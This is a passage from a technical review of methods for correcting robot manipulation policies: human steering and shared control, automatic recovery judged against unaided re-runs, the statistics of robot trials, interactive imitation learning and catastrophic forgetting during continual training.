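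In *Do What You Say* (2025), Wu, Li and colleagues worked with a version of π0 that writes a plan before it moves. It often wrote the right plan and then did something else, such as picking up the cream cheese instead of the soup. They sampled ten sequences of movements, ran each in a copy of the simulator and used GPT-4o to pick the one whose outcome matched the plan. This improved success by up to 15 per cent over earlier methods on new combinations of learned tasks. A real robot has no exact copy of its surroundings in which to test movements, so it would need a model that predicts their outcomes.

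A person can influence the choice as well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, let people click on a target in the camera image while a diffusion policy was refining random noise into a path. At each refinement step, the program also shifts the path $\tau$ towards the clicked point $z$ by reducing their average distance:

$$\xi(\tau, z) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s_t - z \rVert$$

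where $s_t$ is the gripper's position at step $t$ of the path. A strong shift can produce a path unlike anything in the demonstrations. Repeating the refinement several times at each noise level lets the policy pull the path back towards movements it has learned. The researchers tested both versions in a real toy kitchen, along with pushing the arm by hand.

| How the person steered | Robot tried the intended skill | Tried it and succeeded |
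|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 34% |
| Click, one refinement per noise level | 37% | 32% |
| Click, repeated refinement | 71% | 55% |
| Pushing the arm by hand | 89% | 30% |

People who pushed the arm nearly always got the robot to switch to the skill they wanted, but the robot then usually failed because the push had moved it into unfamiliar positions. CorrectVLA carries the same risk, since its bias can move the arm in ways that the policy would never produce on its own. On the xArm7, the corrections targeted grasps that the policy could already make, which may be why they helped.

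### Sharing the controls

A person with a joystick can supply a new target as well as a distance. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, mix the person's command with that of a frozen π0.5:

$$a = \alpha\, a_{\text{VLA}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{human}}$$

When the person lets go, $\alpha$ is 1 and the policy has full control. While the person is steering, the program uses one of three rules:

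- **Takeover:** $\alpha = 0$, so the person has full control of the arm's movement.
- **Equal blending:** $\alpha = 0.5$.
- **Agreement:** $\alpha = 1/(1 + e^{-6\cos\theta})$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two commands. The policy has almost full control when they point the same way, half when they are at right angles, and almost none when they are opposed.

Thirteen people used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup while watching through a webcam. The policy alone succeeded in 8.3 per cent of attempts, and people controlling the arm throughout succeeded in 34.5 per cent. When the person and the policy shared control, they succeeded in 64.3 per cent of attempts with equal blending, 67.2 per cent with the agreement rule and 77.4 per cent with takeover. The person steered about 45 per cent of the time.

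Blending the person's commands with the policy's can go wrong when they conflict. In simulation, equal blending did no better than the person alone (44.0 per cent for both), probably because one task required a long movement in the opposite direction from the policy's, and opposite commands cancel out when weighted equally. Zhou and colleagues also warn that if the policy steers left round an obstacle and the person steers right, the blended command may drive the arm into it.

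Shared control can fix failures that movement adjustments written in advance cannot. In tests with altered goals or swapped object positions, π0.5 succeeded in 15.0 per cent of attempts on its own and in 92.6 to 97.4 per cent when an experienced operator steered for 11 to 30 per cent of the steps. But someone has to watch every attempt, whereas one of the xArm7 corrections took about a minute to write and was used for ten trials. Some people may also prefer to steer without the policy. A man with quadriplegia and long experience of controlling robots succeeded equally often on the real arm with and without the policy's help. He finished faster with the help but found the work harder, and he ranked full manual control first.

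### Keeping what the sentence meant

CorrectVLA replays a correction without learning from it, so a new task or a new change to the workspace needs a new sentence. Other researchers train policies on spoken corrections. A system called FLEX, which researchers at MIT and New York University describe in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), retains part of a sentence's meaning in another way, but it doesn't correct an end-to-end policy. Its robot plans the path $\tau$ with the highest score

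$$R(\tau) = \theta^\top \Phi(\tau)$$

where $\Phi$ is a readable list of properties, such as the distance from a laptop, and $\theta$ gives the weight of each.

Suppose a person tells the robot not to spill coffee on the laptop. A language model adds distance from the laptop to the list of properties, broadens it to cover all electronics, and removes a property that doesn't matter, such as distance from a wooden bowl. Demonstrations then set the weight of each property. The next time the robot carries coffee past a phone, it can avoid the phone without another correction. Twelve people tried the system with a simulated arm and rated it above two methods that could only add or only remove properties. The difference was statistically significant for how well the system understood their intent, but not for ease of use.

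A VLA has no such list for a language model to edit. FLEX also discards the kind of information CorrectVLA depends on. For example, if the person says "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX can identify the laptop as relevant but discards "even further".

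## Does automatic recovery do better than trying again?

An automatic recovery system replaces the person who would otherwise watch the robot and correct it with a sentence or a joystick. Usually, a monitor first raises an alarm, for example because the arm has stopped moving before the task is done. A program then takes over the arm for a few dozen steps and hands control back to the frozen policy, which takes new camera images and continues.

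Developers often test an automatic recovery system by counting the failures it rescues, or by comparing success rates before and after they add it. Both methods can mislead because some failures might have disappeared on a second try without the system, as in the simulated CorrectVLA tests. If a policy succeeds half the time from every starting point, a recovery program that does nothing will seem to rescue half of the policy's failures when the tasks are run again.

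### Running the robot again without help

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured this effect with a placebo. They ran a frozen π0.5 on four simulated RoboTwin tasks, with and without a recovery system, from the same starting arrangements. They also reran the policy without the recovery system to see how often the outcome changed anyway. Each task had 324 starts with three repeats, for a total of 3,888 pairs of runs.

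The researchers ran π0.5 unaided three times from each start, and the outcomes differed for 39 to 60 per cent of starts, depending on the task. When they also fixed the random numbers that π0.5 uses to generate its movements, all three outcomes matched for each of the 100 starts tested. So all of the variation came from the policy's own sampling.

Their recovery system is typical. Its alarm goes off if the arm stalls after a time limit has passed. A network with 75,828 weights then moves the arm for 40 steps, using the 14 joint angles but no camera images. The network learned from 116 rescues by a motion planner that could read exact object positions from the simulator. The researchers kept a rescue only if π0.5 had mostly failed when it continued from the same moment without help.

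| Task | π0.5 alone | Change with recovery, in points (95% interval) | Failures that then succeeded: recovery / plain re-run | Successes that then failed: recovery / plain re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 54.0% | +13.5 (9.4 to 17.7) | 63.5% / 43.2% | 29.1% / 36.8% |
| Rotate a QR code | 60.8% | +0.6 (−2.9 to 4.2) | 40.7% / 43.3% | 25.2% / 27.9% |
| Place an object to the left of another | 38.3% | +2.3 (−1.0 to 5.6) | 22.5% / 20.8% | 30.4% / 33.6% |
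| Place an object to the right of another | 34.0% | −0.8 (−4.3 to 2.5) | 21.5% / 21.5% | 44.2% / 41.8% |

On the QR code task, the system rescues two in five failures, but the placebo, which does nothing, rescues slightly more. Without that comparison, a developer could credit the system with all of its apparent rescues. Even on the hammer task, the only one with a detectable gain, π0.5 achieves about two thirds of the apparent rescue rate on a second try.

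Comparing average success rates from separate test sessions can also mislead. Sheng and colleagues ran the same code on the same 324 hammer pairs in eleven sessions, and the unaided success rate varied over a range of 14.5 points. Chance alone should have produced a range of about 9 points, or somewhat more because the repeats shared starts. They didn't find the cause. A recovery system that has no effect could easily seem to add ten points if it were tested in a session where the success rate happened to be high.

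### The break-even formula

A recovery system that acts on every alarm will also interrupt some runs that were going to succeed. The formula that showed CorrectVLA's microwave correction doing harm applies here too, with $\rho$ again the share of failures rescued and $\beta$ the share of successes broken. If $b$ is the policy's success rate without help, the change for the hammer task is

$$\Delta = (1-b)\,\rho - b\,\beta = 0.46 \times 0.635 - 0.54 \times 0.291 = 0.292 - 0.157 = 0.135$$

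or 13.5 points. In the 972 pairs for this task, that means about 284 failures turned into successes and 153 successes turned into failures, a net gain of 131. For the plain re-run, both numbers come to about 193 and the gain is zero, as it has to be when the same policy runs twice. The recovery system therefore produced some 91 more rescues than chance and broke 40 fewer successes. The placebo doesn't alter the 13.5 points, but it shows how much of the 63.5 per cent the system can take credit for.

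Recovery pays when $\Delta$ is positive, which means

$$\frac{\rho}{\beta} > \frac{b}{1-b}$$

On the hammer task, the left side is 2.18 and the right side is 1.17. The right side rises steeply as the policy improves. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, point out that π0.5 succeeds in 99.2 per cent of runs on one group of LIBERO tasks, or 124 successes for every failure. A recovery system that turned 1 per cent of those successes into failures would cause more failures than it prevented, even if it rescued every run that would otherwise have failed.

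### Moving the arm back

Sheng and colleagues then replaced the learned part with a short script. When the alarm goes off, the script spends 40 steps moving the joints back towards where they were 120 steps earlier, then π0.5 takes over again. They also tried replacing the stall alarm with a timer that goes off at step 148, about a fifth later than the point by which three quarters of successful runs have finished.

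| What happens on the hammer task | Change in success rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Stall alarm, learned network | +13.5 |
| Stall alarm, scripted retreat | +14.9 |
| Timer, scripted retreat | +15.3 |
| Pause, or a fixed movement that ignores the scene | less than 2 either way |
| Planner with exact object positions takes over | about −15 |

The last two rows come from only 324 pairs, and the researchers did not save the planner's run-by-run results, so they trust only the direction of that figure. Pausing also lets π0.5 sample new movements, but it didn't help, so the arm's new position probably matters.

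The network and the timed retreat may not be equally good. Sheng and colleagues decided in advance to call two methods equivalent only if the 90 per cent interval for their difference lay entirely within 5 points of zero. They compared the network with the timed retreat in two rounds and calculated the difference in two ways. Only one of the four intervals met the rule, so they report only that they detected no difference. The 5-point margin was also generous, at 37 per cent of the gain.

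The comparison favored the network, though, because the researchers tuned its settings on separate runs and then gave the script the same settings without tuning them for it. Some of the network's training examples were also retreats, since the planner had often backed the arm up before trying again, so the network may have learned to do little more than the script does.

The retreat gave no detectable gain on the other three tasks. On one of them, placing an object to the left, it turned more successes into failures than a plain re-run did, by 12.6 points (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 24.2). These results cover one policy in one simulator, and an earlier alarm might have helped on some tasks.

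Landeg and Tambe offer broader evidence that retreating helps. Their system, Backtrack, uses the policy's activations to predict failure, then moves the arm back along its recent path. It reverses the arm's recorded movements rather than the commands it received, because a command to push into a table produces no movement to undo. Each policy had the same step limit with and without Backtrack, and steps spent retreating counted towards it. With Backtrack, success on LIBERO's ten long tasks rose from 61.0 to 68.4 per cent for SmolVLA, from 85.3 to 92.4 for π0-FAST and from 94.7 to 96.3 for π0.5.

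The settings were chosen partly on the same runs used to test them. On runs not used to choose the settings, the gains for SmolVLA and π0-FAST held up, but π0.5's shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7. One setting with a more sensitive alarm and a longer retreat lowered π0.5's success rate by 1.9 points. These runs were also all in simulation.

### Starting again from the beginning

The placebo result suggests an even simpler recovery method, which is to let the robot fail, put everything back and run it again. On the hammer task, the robot fails 46 per cent of the time and 43.2 per cent of those failures succeed on a re-run, so one retry after each failure would add 19.9 points to the success rate. That is at least as good as any of the recovery methods in the table. Sheng and colleagues calculated this figure but did not test the method. The robot would have to detect that it had failed, and something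 would have to put the objects back. Where both are possible, Sheng and colleagues recommend comparing any recovery system with a full retry first.

After a robot fails, often nobody can put the objects back where they started. In *FAR*, Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) left the scene as it was after each failure, returned the arm to its starting pose and allowed up to five attempts. On six simulated tasks, these plain retries raised a diffusion policy's success rate from 47.0 to 59.1 per cent. Their method also trains the policy for ten steps after each failure, to make it avoid the movements that seemed to cause the failure, and adds small random changes to its actions. It reached 63.4 per cent. On another benchmark, the figures were 52.2 per cent for one attempt, 64.9 with plain retries and 70.9 with their method.

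Plain retries therefore accounted for about 70 per cent of the improvement. The learning seems to help, but how much is uncertain because the averages vary by several points between training runs.

### When the policy needs a new movement

Going back helps only if the policy can succeed from the earlier position. A robot that repeatedly grasps a pot off-centre may do so again. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, taught the policy what to do after such mistakes:

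1. They ran the policy 100 times per task and measured its errors, such as how far the gripper was from the object when it closed.
2. They created new failures with errors of similar sizes and recorded short demonstrations that put each one right. A motion planner supplied these in simulation, and people did so on the real robot.
3. They trained π0 or π0-FAST on these demonstrations, each with an instruction such as one to grasp again.
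4. While the robot works, a program builds a 3D picture of the gripper and objects at important moments, such as when the gripper closes. If something is out of place, it gives the policy the matching corrective instruction.

They compared this with a rollback, which used the same 3D checks but returned the robot to the end of the previous stage and continued with the ordinary instructions.

| Task | π0 | π0 with rollback | π0 with CARE |
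|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a pot with two arms | 57% | 67% | 91% |
| Place two shoes | 14% | 18% | 40% |
| Stack three cubes | 48% | 52% | 61% |
| Average | 39.7% | 45.7% | 64.0% |

The policies without corrective demonstrations got the same number of extra ordinary demonstrations instead, so CARE's advantage didn't come just from having more data. The rollback also partly controls for the benefit of another try. The remaining gap of 18.3 points is good evidence that the corrective movements helped, although Xiao and colleagues report no uncertainty intervals and no unaided re-runs from the same starts.

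In a separate test on five tasks, the corrective demonstrations and the 3D checks worked best together. The average success rate was 31.6 per cent for π0 alone, 35.8 with only the checks, 40.8 with only the demonstrations and 54.8 with both. On a real two-armed robot, with 100 trials for each of four tasks, CARE raised π0's average success rate from 30.8 to 50.0 per cent.

This doesn't contradict the hammer results. The network that Sheng and colleagues tested takes over for 40 steps without observing the objects, and π0.5 then has to finish the task with its existing skills. CARE's corrections come from the policy itself, which observes the misplaced pot and has been trained to grasp it again. But CARE changes the policy's weights, so a developer has to check that the training hasn't damaged other skills. Unlike a scripted retreat, CARE also needs demonstrations for each type of error.

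### Ranking movements before making them

Waiting for an alarm gives the robot time to knock something over. A program can instead choose among the policy's own action chunks before the robot moves, as in the earlier tests with a drawn gripper path. Researchers call this action verification. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, had a frozen π0.5 generate two action chunks at each decision. A small network, the verifier, estimates for each chunk $U$

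$$Q(x, U) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid x, U, \text{ then } \pi_{0.5} \text{ continues})$$

where $x$ is the current situation plus a short history of images and movements. The robot executes the start of the chunk with the higher score. The verifier learned from 100 runs per task in simulation, and the only label was whether each run had succeeded. Every chunk in a failed run therefore counts as a failure, including those from before anything went wrong. This is crude, but good chunks should still appear more often in successful runs.

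Hsieh and colleagues included a control that picked one of the two chunks at random. On four long LIBERO tasks, π0.5 alone succeeded in 78.8 per cent of runs, random choice in 77.5 and the verifier in 82.3. Random choice should do as well as the policy alone, so the 1.3-point difference between them is luck. The verifier's 3.5-point gain over π0.5 alone isn't much larger. With 600 runs for each method, treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that gain would run from about −1 to +8 points.

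The gain on a real arm is much more convincing, though these trials had no random-choice control. Success rose from 44.7 to 67.3 per cent, with 50 trials for each method on each of three tasks. The largest gain was in putting a soft toy on a plate, from 32 successes to 47. When the toy started far away, the policy alone sometimes closed the gripper before reaching it, while the robot with the verifier kept moving towards it. This failure resembles that of the arm that closes its gripper short of the black bowl. The verifier could reduce such failures without anyone diagnosing them.

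*ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also includes planned repairs among the robot's options. Its program predicts how far the task would progress if the robot continued, moved its head camera for a better view, or grasped again along a newly planned path. It then picks the option with the most predicted progress, so it needs no separate alarm to trigger a repair. In five simulated tasks with hidden or moved objects, the frozen π0.5 policy succeeded in 13.3 per cent of runs, the best fixed repair strategy in 21.7 per cent and the program in 30.0 per cent.

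### What a sound test of a repair needs

A developer should run the robot with and without the repair from the same starts, because some starts are much harder than others. The evidence then lies in the pairs with different outcomes. If the repair makes no difference, each such pair is as likely to favour one side as the other, like a coin toss. *McNemar's test* calculates how surprising the split is. In *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026), two methods controlled a real arm from 40 marked placements. In one setting, 19 placements favoured the new method and one favoured the old. The chance of so uneven a split from 20 fair coin tosses is

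$$\frac{2\,(1 + 20)}{2^{20}} \approx 0.00004$$

In an easier setting the split was 11 to 4, which chance would match or exceed about 12 per cent of the time.

Careful operators can recreate a real scene closely, though never exactly. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) compared policies at the Toyota Research Institute. Operators laid a picture of the intended scene over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. They then ran every policy from that starting scene in random order, without knowing which policy was running.

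To test a repair, the developer needs at least two more runs from each start: an unaided re-run as the placebo, and a run with something simple, such as the scripted retreat, triggered by the same alarm. The developer also has to include starts from which the policy succeeds, to catch cases where the repair turns a success into a failure. On a real robot, such cases can be more serious than a lost attempt. Sheng and colleagues warn that a retreat at the wrong moment could cause a collision.

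All this takes many trials, and robot studies often report ten. Nine successes out of ten sounds like a reliable robot. The Wilson interval, which *DynamicManip* (2026) uses for its simulation results, gives the range of true success rates that fit such a result reasonably well. For $s$ successes in $n$ trials it is

$$\frac{s + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{s(n-s)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With $s = 9$ and $n = 10$, this comes to $(10.92 \pm 2.67)/13.84$, or 60 to 98 per cent. The robot might fail two times in five or almost never. With 90 successes out of 100, the range is 83 to 94 per cent. The simpler calculation in *RoboLab* (2026) gives about 19 points either side of 90 per cent for ten trials, so its upper end is an impossible 109 per cent. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, or an exact one, for rates near 0 or 100 per cent for this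 reason.

Comparing two results is harder still. If a robot succeeds six times out of ten before a repair and nine times out of ten after it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30 per cent of the time. *Physical AI* calculates that a developer needs about 356 independent trials per policy to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one. Many studies don't report the number of trials, which readers need for such a calculation. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found a trial count in only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands.

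Even several hundred trials can lead to the wrong conclusion when the effect is small. After 324 pairs on the QR code task, the ratio of rescues to breakages was 1.31, clearly below the 1.72 needed to break even. After 972 pairs, the ratio was 1.61 and the break-even ratio was 1.55, so the recovery system had looked harmful at first but now seemed to make no difference.

A developer who runs ten trials, adds more if the result is inconclusive and stops at the first favourable result is more likely to mistake luck for a real improvement. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that allows for repeated checks. The developer sets the acceptable risk of a false result and a maximum number of trials in advance, then checks the results after every pair of runs. The test ends early when the difference between policies is large,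 and it needs up to 32 per cent fewer trials than earlier methods of this kind. If the policies are too close to separate within the maximum number of trials, the result is inconclusive.

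## What happens when corrections are trained into the policy?

Spoken corrections, joystick control and scripted retreats mostly leave the policy's weights unchanged, so the robot is likely to repeat the mistake unless the correction is applied again. Training the correction into the policy could make it permanent. But all the robot's skills use the same weights, so the training may change other skills too.

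### Why more good demonstrations may not help

A skilled person rarely gets into the situations where the robot fails, so even a thousand more demonstrations of the task done well might not show what to do once the arm has drifted 3 cm to the left. They might make the drift rarer, which is useful because early mistakes can do so much harm, but they don't help a robot that has already drifted. In the CARE experiments, demonstrations of correcting a mistake helped π0 more than the same number of ordinary ones.

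Extra demonstrations can also leave a bad habit in place. CUPID improved some policies by removing demonstrations that taught the wrong movement.

### Correcting the robot where it goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a way to collect advice in the situations that the robot itself gets into. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy $\hat\pi_t$ on the data collected so far, which at first is a set of ordinary demonstrations.
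2. Run the robot under a mixture of the expert $\pi^*$ and the policy. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the mixture as $\beta_t\pi^* + (1-\beta_t)\hat\pi_t$, where $\beta_t$ is the expert's share of the control.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in every situation $s$ that came up, including those the policy caused.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data $\mathcal{D}_t$ and train the next policy on everything:

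$$\hat\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_\pi \sum_{s \in \mathcal{D}_t} \ell\big(\pi(s), \pi^*(s)\big)$$

If the arm drifts 3 cm to the left in the first round, the second policy learns from the expert's advice for that position. Keeping the old data also matters, because a policy trained only on the latest round could lose what it had learned.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. A program can label thousands of situations without tiring, but a person would have to provide 1,000 labels for a 20-second run at 50 commands a second, each for a movement that the person did not get to carry out.

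Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people label badly when their actions don't control the car. A driver who turns the wheel and sees the car do something else feels a lag in the controls and adjusts for it, even though there is none. Leaving a half-trained policy in charge of a car is also dangerous. In their human-gated version of DAgger, the policy drives until the person thinks it is getting into trouble. The person then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. Training uses the person's actions from these takeovers. In simulated and real driving, this worked better than both DAgger and behaviour cloning.

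However, a person has to watch the robot the whole time. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes the alternative, in which the robot requests help. Some of these methods train several policies and request help when the policies' actions disagree. This reduces how much the person has to watch, but the robot won't request help when it has high confidence in a wrong action.

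People can also give corrections in words. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), one policy issued short spoken-style commands and a second policy turned them into movements. A person could interrupt with a better command, and the system later trained the first policy on these interruptions. On three long two-armed tasks, this raised the success rate by 20 per cent with no new demonstrations of movement. The trained policy did almost as well as a person giving live commands, but neither was close to perfect. Most of the remaining failures came from the second policy, which could not always carry out a good command.

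### Learning from the robot's own attempts

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) presents RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5. RECAP combines takeovers with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a score for its results. The researchers found that corrections alone were unlikely to fix everything, because a takeover disrupts the task, even experts intervene inconsistently, and a few interventions do little to make a robot faster. RECAP therefore also learns from attempts that nobody corrected.

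After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a success and a large negative number at the end of a failure. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict the total reward still to come, which in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. RECAP then scores each recorded movement by its advantage, meaning how much better things went over the next $N$ steps than the value function had predicted:

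$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 300 more steps. Fifty steps later it predicts 230. The advantage is $-50 - 230 + 300 = 20$, so the movement saved 20 steps. If the robot had crumpled the shirt and the prediction had risen to 320, the advantage would have been −70.

The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with a label added to its input: "Advantage: positive" if the movement's advantage was above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that experts correct well. When the robot works, its input always includes the positive label, so the policy can learn from bad movements, such as crumpling a shirt, without learning to repeat them.

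Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso with a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. On espresso and a varied laundry task, the final policies had more than twice as many successes per hour as versions fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and about half the failure rate. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on everything except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

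This took a lot of robot time. Two rounds of 300 attempts at the T-shirt and shorts task, all without human corrections, raised successes per hour by about 50 per cent. Box assembly had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers in each round. Its successes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting level.

In one experiment that resembled an ordinary repair, the policy often folded an orange T-shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers started every attempt from an arrangement that tended to cause this error. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, again without corrections, the policy folded the shirt properly 97 per cent of the time. Nobody had to find out why the collar ended up facing down. But if every attempt lasted the full 200 seconds allowed, the 1,200 attempts would take about 67 hours, whereas a person could write a correction for the xArm7's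 missed grasps in about a minute.

In each round, Amin and colleagues started from the original pretrained policy and trained it on all the data collected for the task. They found that this helped avoid drift, which can build up when each round starts from the previous round's weights. Each policy was specialised to one kind of task, so the results don't show how the training affected performance on other tasks.

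### Building a correction from a failed attempt

A failed attempt shows what the robot did wrong but not what it should have done. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to fill in the missing action without asking a person. They train three networks on about a million samples from videos of people handling objects: a policy, a dynamics model that predicts how the scene will look after a movement, and a network that estimates how close a scene is to success. To make human and robot data comparable, they describe every movement by the position and angle of the wrist and how far the hand is closed.

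Their method, DGAC, works through the moments of a failed attempt. For each one:

1. It looks through successful attempts for moments with about the same estimated progress, and picks the one that looks most similar. If even the best match is too different, it makes no correction.
2. It generates several candidate movements. The policy produces a movement by refining random noise in a direction $v$, and DGAC mixes the direction for the failed moment $h$ with the direction for the successful one $\tilde h$:

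$$v = v(h) + w\,[v(\tilde h) - v(h)], \qquad 0.1 < w < 1$$

3. The dynamics model predicts the result of each candidate, and the third network scores it.
4. The best candidate replaces the failed movement in the training data.

Because $w$ stays below 1, each candidate still depends partly on where the objects are now. If the bowl stood 5 cm further left in the successful attempt, the robot could miss it by copying that attempt's movement.

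Across seven real tasks, such as putting socks in a drawer and taking a drink from a microwave, average success rose from 40 to 81 per cent. Each task used 25 demonstrations and two rounds of 20 attempts. People reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded, but gave no corrections.

Not all of the gain came from the invented movements. On five of the tasks, Chen and colleagues trained versions of the policy on the same recorded attempts, varying only how they handled the failed ones. They ran 75 trials of each version.

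| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 41.3% |
| Robot's own attempts added, no corrections | 62.7% |
| Failed movements replaced by copies from similar successes | 58.7% |
| Imagined attempts by the current policy added, if they scored well | 70.7% |
| Failed movements replaced by DGAC's lowest-scoring candidates | 48.0% |
| Failed movements replaced by DGAC's best candidates | 85.3% |

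About half of the improvement from 41.3 to 85.3 per cent came from practice alone, and the other half came from the corrections. Bad corrections led to worse results than no corrections.

Chen and colleagues also tested the candidates in 30 failed situations. They restored each situation three times, to try the best, the middle-ranked and the worst candidate, and let the original policy continue after that one movement. The best candidate led to success in 19 of the 30 situations, the middle-ranked one in 10 and the worst in one. They did not report results for the original policy continuing without a candidate, saying that it typically failed again. The middle-ranked candidates are a rough substitute for that comparison, and their results suggest that perhaps half of the 19 recoveries needed only a different movement and that the ranking accounts for the rest.

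DGAC works best on near misses. Two people sorted 37 failures by how far the gripper was from a successful path when things went wrong. All 14 of the small errors, typically under 3 cm, produced usable corrections, as did 10 of the 15 larger ones. In the other eight the task had become impossible, yet three of these still produced "corrections", which made up about 7 per cent of the corrective training data. DGAC should handle a failure such as a gripper closing slightly short of a bowl, whether the policy misjudged the position or closed the gripper too early. If a robot had never come close to doing the task, DGAC would have no successful attempts to draw on.

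DGAC also raised π0.5's success rate on the five tasks from 68.0 to 88.0 per cent, compared with a version of RECAP without human corrections. This doesn't show that DGAC is better than the full RECAP, which uses human takeovers and far more attempts on much longer tasks.

### Why training one skill can damage another

Suppose a policy computes how far to open the gripper, in centimetres, as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $(1, 0)$ for a cup and $(1, 1)$ for a bowl. With weights $(4, 0)$, the gripper opens 4 cm for both, which is right for the cup, but the bowl needs 8 cm.

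A developer now trains the policy on bowls alone. Both weights contribute equally to the bowl's error, so training changes them equally and stops at $(6, 2)$. The policy now gives the correct 8 cm for the bowl, but it gives 6 cm for the cup. The weights $(4, 4)$ would have worked for both objects, but they fit the bowl data no better than $(6, 2)$. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites weights that an old skill depends on.

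For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights of a well-trained network, the loss on the old task rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the old behaviour is to each weight. In the example the change $(2, 2)$ costs 2 on the cup, using half the squared error as the loss. The change $(0, 4)$ costs nothing, because the cup doesn't use the second weight.

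The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some old data into the new training data. If the developer includes a few cup examples, the only weights that fit all the data are $(4, 4)$.

### How much do robot policies forget?

Studies published in 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether policies forget earlier tasks when trained on new ones. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found severe forgetting on real robots after fine-tuning all of π0.5's weights on five one-armed tasks in turn, with 500 demonstrations per task. Policies trained separately on each task averaged 86.9 out of 100, with partial credit for completed steps, while the policy trained on the tasks in sequence averaged 31.4. It had entirely forgotten how to hang a cup on a rack, and it scored 20 for stacking bowls, compared with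 100 for the policy trained on that task alone.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that, when trained with replay, π0 and GR00T N1.5 forgot almost nothing as they learned new simulated LIBERO tasks, while smaller policies without pretraining forgot much more. Without replay, both pretrained models forgot about as badly as π0.5 did on the real robot.

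Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found little forgetting even without replay. They used on-policy reinforcement learning, where the policy learns only from attempts made by its current version, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, $B$ is 4,096 by 32 and $A$ is 32 by 4,096, so training adjusts only about 262,000 numbers.

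The table shows how many points the policies lost on earlier tasks as they learned later ones. The studies average the losses in slightly different ways, so only large differences mean much.

| Policy and training | Tasks | Lost without replay | Lost with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, demonstrations, all weights | Five real, one arm | 81.0 | gained 1.5 |
| π0.5, demonstrations, all weights | Five real, two arms | 68.6 | gained 1.9 |
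| π0, demonstrations | Two LIBERO groups | 69.6 and 56.2 | gained 0.7 and 7.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, demonstrations | Two LIBERO groups | 75.2 and 75.8 | 0.4 and 8.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, demonstrations, LoRA | One LIBERO group | 78.7 | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT, reinforcement learning, LoRA | One LIBERO group | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, reinforcement learning, all weights | One LIBERO group | 40.9 | – |

The results mostly agree when compared side by side. Every policy that learned from demonstrations without replay forgot most of its earlier tasks, both in simulation and on real robots, and LoRA didn't prevent this. With replay, all the large pretrained models kept nearly everything they had learned.

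Without replay, policies forget similar amounts in simulation and on real robots, so these results don't show much effect of simulation. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests understate forgetting, and their reasons are sensible. LIBERO's tasks resemble one another, some models may have been trained on them during pretraining, and researchers often scale the robot's movements using data from tasks that the policy has not yet reached.

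Replay doesn't need much old data. When Zhu and colleagues taught the fifth task, they kept only 25 of the 500 demonstrations for each earlier task and drew a fifth of the training batches from them. Using old data in a twentieth of the batches left a loss of 21.1 points, while using it in half of them made new tasks harder to learn. The best mix also depends on the tasks. When one-armed and two-armed tasks alternated, the usual setting damaged the two-armed skills, so the team replayed those twice as often as the others.

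A skill that has disappeared from the robot's behaviour may still be partly stored in the weights. In the LIBERO experiments, π0 relearned a forgotten task in 6 to 11 per cent of the original training steps, so a developer who notices the loss and still has the demonstrations could restore the skill with fairly little retraining. A small policy without pretraining needed from a third to almost twice the original number of steps.

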